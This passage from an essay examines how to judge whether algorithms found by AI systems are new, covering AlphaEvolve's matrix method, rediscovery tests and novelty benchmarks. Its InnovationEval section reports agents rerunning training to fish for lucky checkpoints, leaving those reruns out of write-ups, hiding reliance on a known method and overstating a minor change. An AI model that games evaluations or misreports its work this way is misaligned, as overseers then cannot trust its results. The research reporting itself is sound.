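(XAY⁻¹)(YBZ⁻¹) = X(AB)Z⁻¹.

Anyone with a method for multiplying matrices A and B can make another by transforming A and B, applying the original method, and undoing the transformation at the end. Since the transformation is fixed, its effect can go into the method's weights, and the number of products stays the same. Mathematicians count two methods as equivalent if such a transformation, possibly combined with reordering or transposing the three sets of weights, turns one into the other.

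Moran, Schwartz and Yuan (2026), in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication*, worked out when a method with complex weights has an equivalent with only real or rational ones. For each product t, they multiply its three weight matrices to get Mₜ = OₜPₜQₜ. Let M̄ₜ be the same matrix with i replaced by −i throughout. If a real version exists, there must be a single matrix S with

S Mₜ = M̄ₜ S for every t, and S S̄ = I.

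Finding S mostly means solving linear equations, so a computer can determine whether it exists. Moran and colleagues proved that Kaporin's method has no equivalent with only real weights. Dumas and colleagues had already constructed a method with only rational weights that is equivalent to AlphaEvolve's. AlphaEvolve's method therefore cannot be equivalent to Kaporin's, because the rational version would then be equivalent to Kaporin's too.

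This result shows what no literature search could, that AlphaEvolve's method is not a disguised copy of the one in Kaporin's paper, even if that paper was in the training data. As far as anyone has found, AlphaEvolve's way of reaching 48 was new, although the number itself had already been published.

It is harder to tell whether the method contains a new idea. The language model improved a program that searches for the weights by gradient descent, and that program found the 48 products. Kaporin had searched for solutions of the same equations by nonlinear least squares, and Moran and colleagues list similar numerical searches among the field's established techniques, so the approach was an improved version of a known one. The resulting method has a rich set of symmetries, which might reflect an underlying principle, but Dumas and colleagues write that little is known about where such symmetries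 come from.

### What people made of the 48

The rational version was useful because it avoids complex arithmetic, which is slower. It works in any number system that allows division by 2. Moran and colleagues proved that the weights can't all be whole numbers. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), by the three researchers who produced the first rational version, looks for equivalent algorithms with smaller rounding errors.

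Later work also reduced the number of additions. Dumas and colleagues' program for the rational version required 315 operations besides the 48 multiplications. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces that to 204. Repeated on blocks down to single numbers, this version takes about 7.375 × n^2.7925 operations to multiply two n × n matrices, while Winograd's well-known rearrangement of Strassen's method takes about 6 × n^2.8074. The method with 48 multiplications therefore needs fewer operations only for matrices with more than about a million rows, and the 2026 paper reports no measured gain in running time.

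This doesn't make the method less new, but it shows that novelty has little to do with usefulness. AlphaEvolve's rules for splitting up large multiplications are probably less novel, yet they had already cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

### A known method in a new place

Zelikman and colleagues had GPT-4 improve a program that itself calls GPT-4 to improve code. The model proposed beam search, genetic algorithms and simulated annealing, which are all old search methods. Using them to organise calls to a language model was much more recent, and some of the proposals resembled methods that other researchers published only after GPT-4's training data ended.

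That is decent evidence that GPT-4 hadn't copied the combinations from those papers. But even if GPT-4 came up with them independently, they weren't new to the literature, because the other researchers had published by the time Zelikman and colleagues did. The underlying idea was hardly new either, since genetic programming had long applied genetic algorithms to computer programs. Zelikman and colleagues also told GPT-4 in the task description that it was improving a program that searches for better code, so a genetic algorithm was a fairly obvious thing to try.

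A small change to a known method can still deserve credit. Strassen's recursion used an old technique, dividing a problem into smaller copies of itself, but the set of seven products that made it worthwhile was new. When a method is transferred to a new problem, the credit can depend on how much had to change for it to work there. If it worked unchanged, the search has found a new application, but if it failed until someone replaced one of its parts, the replacement may be the discovery.

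### An old algorithm in unfamiliar notation

A search can also rediscover a known algorithm without anyone noticing. Dumas and colleagues demonstrate this with Strassen's method from 1969. A simple transformation fills its seven products with the imaginary unit i, and the result looks like a new method for complex matrices. Hans Friedrich de Groote proved in 1978 that all methods for 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications are equivalent to Strassen's, so a search that found one with unfamiliar weights would only have rediscovered his method.

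Most algorithms have no such theorem, but one can still compare what they do. Two bin-packing rules that choose the same bin for every item on thousands of varied instances are probably the same rule, however different the code looks. This comparison can catch cases like FunSearch's second-placed rule, which turns into first fit when the gaps are large. It fails if the instances don't include situations where the rules differ, and it can't detect a known method with a slightly changed constant.

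A rediscovered algorithm adds nothing to what is already known. But if it was absent from the training data, rediscovering it is good evidence of the system's ability, just as a teenager's proof of a known theorem is good evidence of the teenager's ability if they had never seen it proved.

### Records set by small changes

In a popular contest, AI researchers try to train a small image classifier as quickly as possible. The blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both beat the previous best human solution, mostly by shortening its training schedule. That schedule had 10.5 passes through the data, including some padding, and every run of both models cut this to between 9 and 9.75. The records were real, but the post calls such changes "shallow", a term from the evaluation organisation METR for modifying a baseline without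 a new idea.

*Muon*, by contrast, is an optimiser that researchers developed during a similar contest for language models, through original work on adjusting the updates to a network's weights. It cut training time by 21%, according to the post *an apple picking model for ai r and d*. The schedule was cut by 7 to 14%, so the size of the gain hardly distinguishes the two. They differ because a tuning tool could have found the shorter schedule, whereas changing the constants in the old script could not have turned its optimiser into Muon.

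A tiny gain can also come from a change in structure. For example, the asymmetric packing of 26 circles narrowly beat Packomania's symmetric record. If each is the best among similar packings, small adjustments to the old one could not have led to the new one. For a packing, which circles touch is a better guide to novelty than the score.

### Training cut-off dates

The simplest evidence for premise 4 is that a method was first published after the model's training data ended, since the model then can't have learned it from the publication.

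However, the idea may have appeared earlier in a talk, a thesis, a code repository or a preprint with another title. Developers also don't always disclose what data they add in later stages of training. The strongest version of the test therefore uses a model with a documented cut-off and no internet access, and a method whose history is easy to trace.

Even then, the date rules out only copying from a later paper. If that paper combines two well-known techniques, a model that knows both may combine them too. That would be as much evidence that the combination was easy to think of as that the model is inventive.

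A method's presence in the training data also doesn't prove that it contributed to the result, because models don't retain everything they are trained on. To test whether it did, researchers can search public training data for the method and retrain a small model without the matching documents, but retraining the models that set records is far too expensive.

### Literature searches and expert review

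A literature search works best when it covers every name the problem has had. A search for fast 4 × 4 matrix multiplication limited to papers about Strassen's algorithm could miss Winograd's paper, which is about inner products, and Kaporin's, whose title mentions only the Brent equations. Language models can read far more papers than a person can, but their judgments of novelty also need testing. In *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*, Wiggers (2026) announces a benchmark from the research institute Ai2 for testing these judgments.

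Experts are more likely to recognise a familiar idea in unfamiliar code. TTT-Discover, a system that retrains its model during the search, produced a GPU kernel at least 15% faster than the best human ones. The engineers who had set the task described its strategy as similar to that of the best human kernels "but executed better", particularly in combining complex operations into one step. The kernel set a record by a wide margin without using a new idea, which could not be seen from its running time.

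Knowing that a program came from an AI can make reviewers too impressed or too dismissive. A blind review would mix the program with programs written by people, put them all in the same coding style, and ask reviewers which ones contain an idea they haven't seen before. It should also include a few obscure published methods. If reviewers call half of those new, their opinion that the AI's program is new is weak evidence.

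A good blind panel is hard to assemble for a specialised problem, since the few people who know the literature well enough may recognise one another's work. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes another approach, used by a Princeton project called CRUX. The project gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't have read the answers, and had the researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. The researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. They knew the subject as well as anyone could, but they may also have judged an unfamiliar approach against the one they had chosen themselves.

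### Hiding a recent human method

A more measurable test asks a model to come up with something as good as a recent human invention it hasn't seen. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises one such test, InnovationEval, built by the research organisation Epoch AI. The hidden invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a language model learns from its own previous mistakes.

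GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received a strong existing training method as a baseline, 3,000 hours of GPU time and instructions to develop a new technique that would beat it. They had no internet access. The result is the share of the human gain that the agent achieved:

(agent's score − baseline) / (SDPO's score − baseline).

GPT-5.6 Sol's share was 15%, counting only the part of its method that was within the rules and comparing the methods after similar running times. On a generous reading, its share was 35%, but its method made training much slower. Claude Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

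Sol's small improvement also seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. Fable 5 described the reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing in its own.

The write-ups were just as unreliable about novelty. They described the new mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged existing work, although the models' reasoning showed that the models had built on it. That reasoning provides evidence about premise 4 that nobody has for a human inventor. If it shows the model recalling an old method, that is strong evidence of borrowing, but the lack of any such recall doesn't prove originality.

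Two newer models came out before Epoch AI finished the write-up. Both had prior knowledge of SDPO, but neither matched the human result. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any model with a method derived from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its account never mentioned SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several failed experiments, and presented another change as its main novelty, although that change contributed little to the score.

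Owen and Bye also report that Fable 5 did not match the SDPO paper's score even when given the paper's text. The 15% therefore doesn't measure inventiveness alone, because a model with exactly the right idea would also have fallen short. A fairer scale would set 100% at the score the same model reaches with the paper. If a model reached 60% of the human gain with the paper and 15% without it, the missing idea would account for 45 points of the shortfall and poor execution for the other 40.

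The test has no human control group. SDPO is one successful method out of many that researchers tried around that time, and most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would presumably not have found anything as good. The agents did worse than a selected human success, which doesn't show that they did worse than a typical researcher would have. The test also used only one hidden method.

The test's biggest practical weakness is that a method can be used only between its publication and the next models' training. Here, that period ended before the report was out. Epoch AI plans to repeat the exercise, which will need a newly invented method each time. Unpublished methods, as in the Princeton project, can be used for longer if the researchers are willing to delay publication.

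### Scoring novelty on Kaggle problems

All these tests apply to one result at a time. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?*, Bhushan, Zhang and Wang (2026) tried to measure novelty across thousands of programs, using ten Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. They tested GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B in the agent framework AIDE, and also tested Qwen3-32B in a second framework, AIRA-Dojo. For the main comparisons, they ran each combination of model and framework eight times per competition, limiting each run to eight hours and ten working solutions.

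They borrowed the terms P-creativity and H-creativity from Boden but changed the meaning of P-creativity. They measure it by comparing a solution with the agent's earlier solutions in the same run, so it shows whether the solution is new in that run, not whether it is new to the model. For H-creativity, they compare the solution with the public human notebooks for the competition, which numbered between 877 and 3,747.

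To check the within-run measure, three people rated 300 solutions from 0 (routine, such as changing a learning rate) to 4 (transformational). GPT-5's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.73 with theirs. Embedding distance to the most similar earlier solution, which is close to what ShinkaEvolve's filter starts from, had a correlation of 0.64 with the human ratings. Code similarity is therefore a usable but rougher guide, so it makes sense that ShinkaEvolve also uses a language model to judge doubtful cases.

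Comparing each new solution with thousands of notebooks would be impractical, so to measure H-creativity the system retrieves the most similar human solutions, and GPT-5 rates how much the new solution differs from them on a scale from 0 to 4.

| Solutions | Average H-creativity |
|---|---|
| Human bronze medallists | 0.29 |
| Human silver medallists | 0.52 |
| Human gold medallists | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-32B in AIRA-Dojo | 0.80 |
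| Qwen3-32B in AIDE | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 in AIDE | 1.42 |
| Agents' solutions to a different competition | 2.39 |

GPT-5's solutions were almost twice as novel as those of gold medallists, but only 17 of its 80 runs reached medal level. People with more novel solutions tended to win better medals, but within the agents' runs, changes in novelty were almost uncorrelated with changes in score.

The bottom row of the table shows that a program can score high on novelty without addressing the problem. Bhushan and colleagues took solutions to one competition and scored them as if they were meant for another with a different type of data, such as images instead of text. These solutions got the highest novelty scores. Any program that attempts the right problem would be closer to the human solutions than one that attempts the wrong one, so GPT-5's lower score doesn't confirm that its novelty is genuine,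 though Bhushan and colleagues see it that way.

The comparison with people is also biased. The medallists' notebooks date from after the competitions ended, when the medallists could build on everything the community had shared, and their novelty is measured against that same community's notebooks. Some of their low novelty may just reflect sensible reuse of what works. Human raters checked the within-run scores but not the H-creativity scores. A standard textbook technique counts as novel if nobody published it for that competition, so "new to these Kaggle notebooks" would be a more accurate name for the measure.

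The evidence on how novelty changes during a run is more convincing. In AIDE with Qwen3-32B, about 75% of the model's reasoning early in a run considered fundamentally different approaches, compared with about 25% by the end. The share spent adjusting parameters rose from about 15% to over half. In one GPT-5 run on a cassava leaf disease task, the fourth solution received the maximum H-creativity score of 4. The agent then kept refining that approach, and its accuracy stayed the same for six solutions in a row.

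This run also shows why the two measures need separate names. Under Boden's definitions, H-creativity is a special case of P-creativity, because an idea that is new to everyone must be new to its inventor. Bhushan and colleagues make the same argument, but it does not hold for their definitions. An agent that resubmits its own unusual solution scores 0 for novelty within the run, although the solution is as far from the human ones as before.
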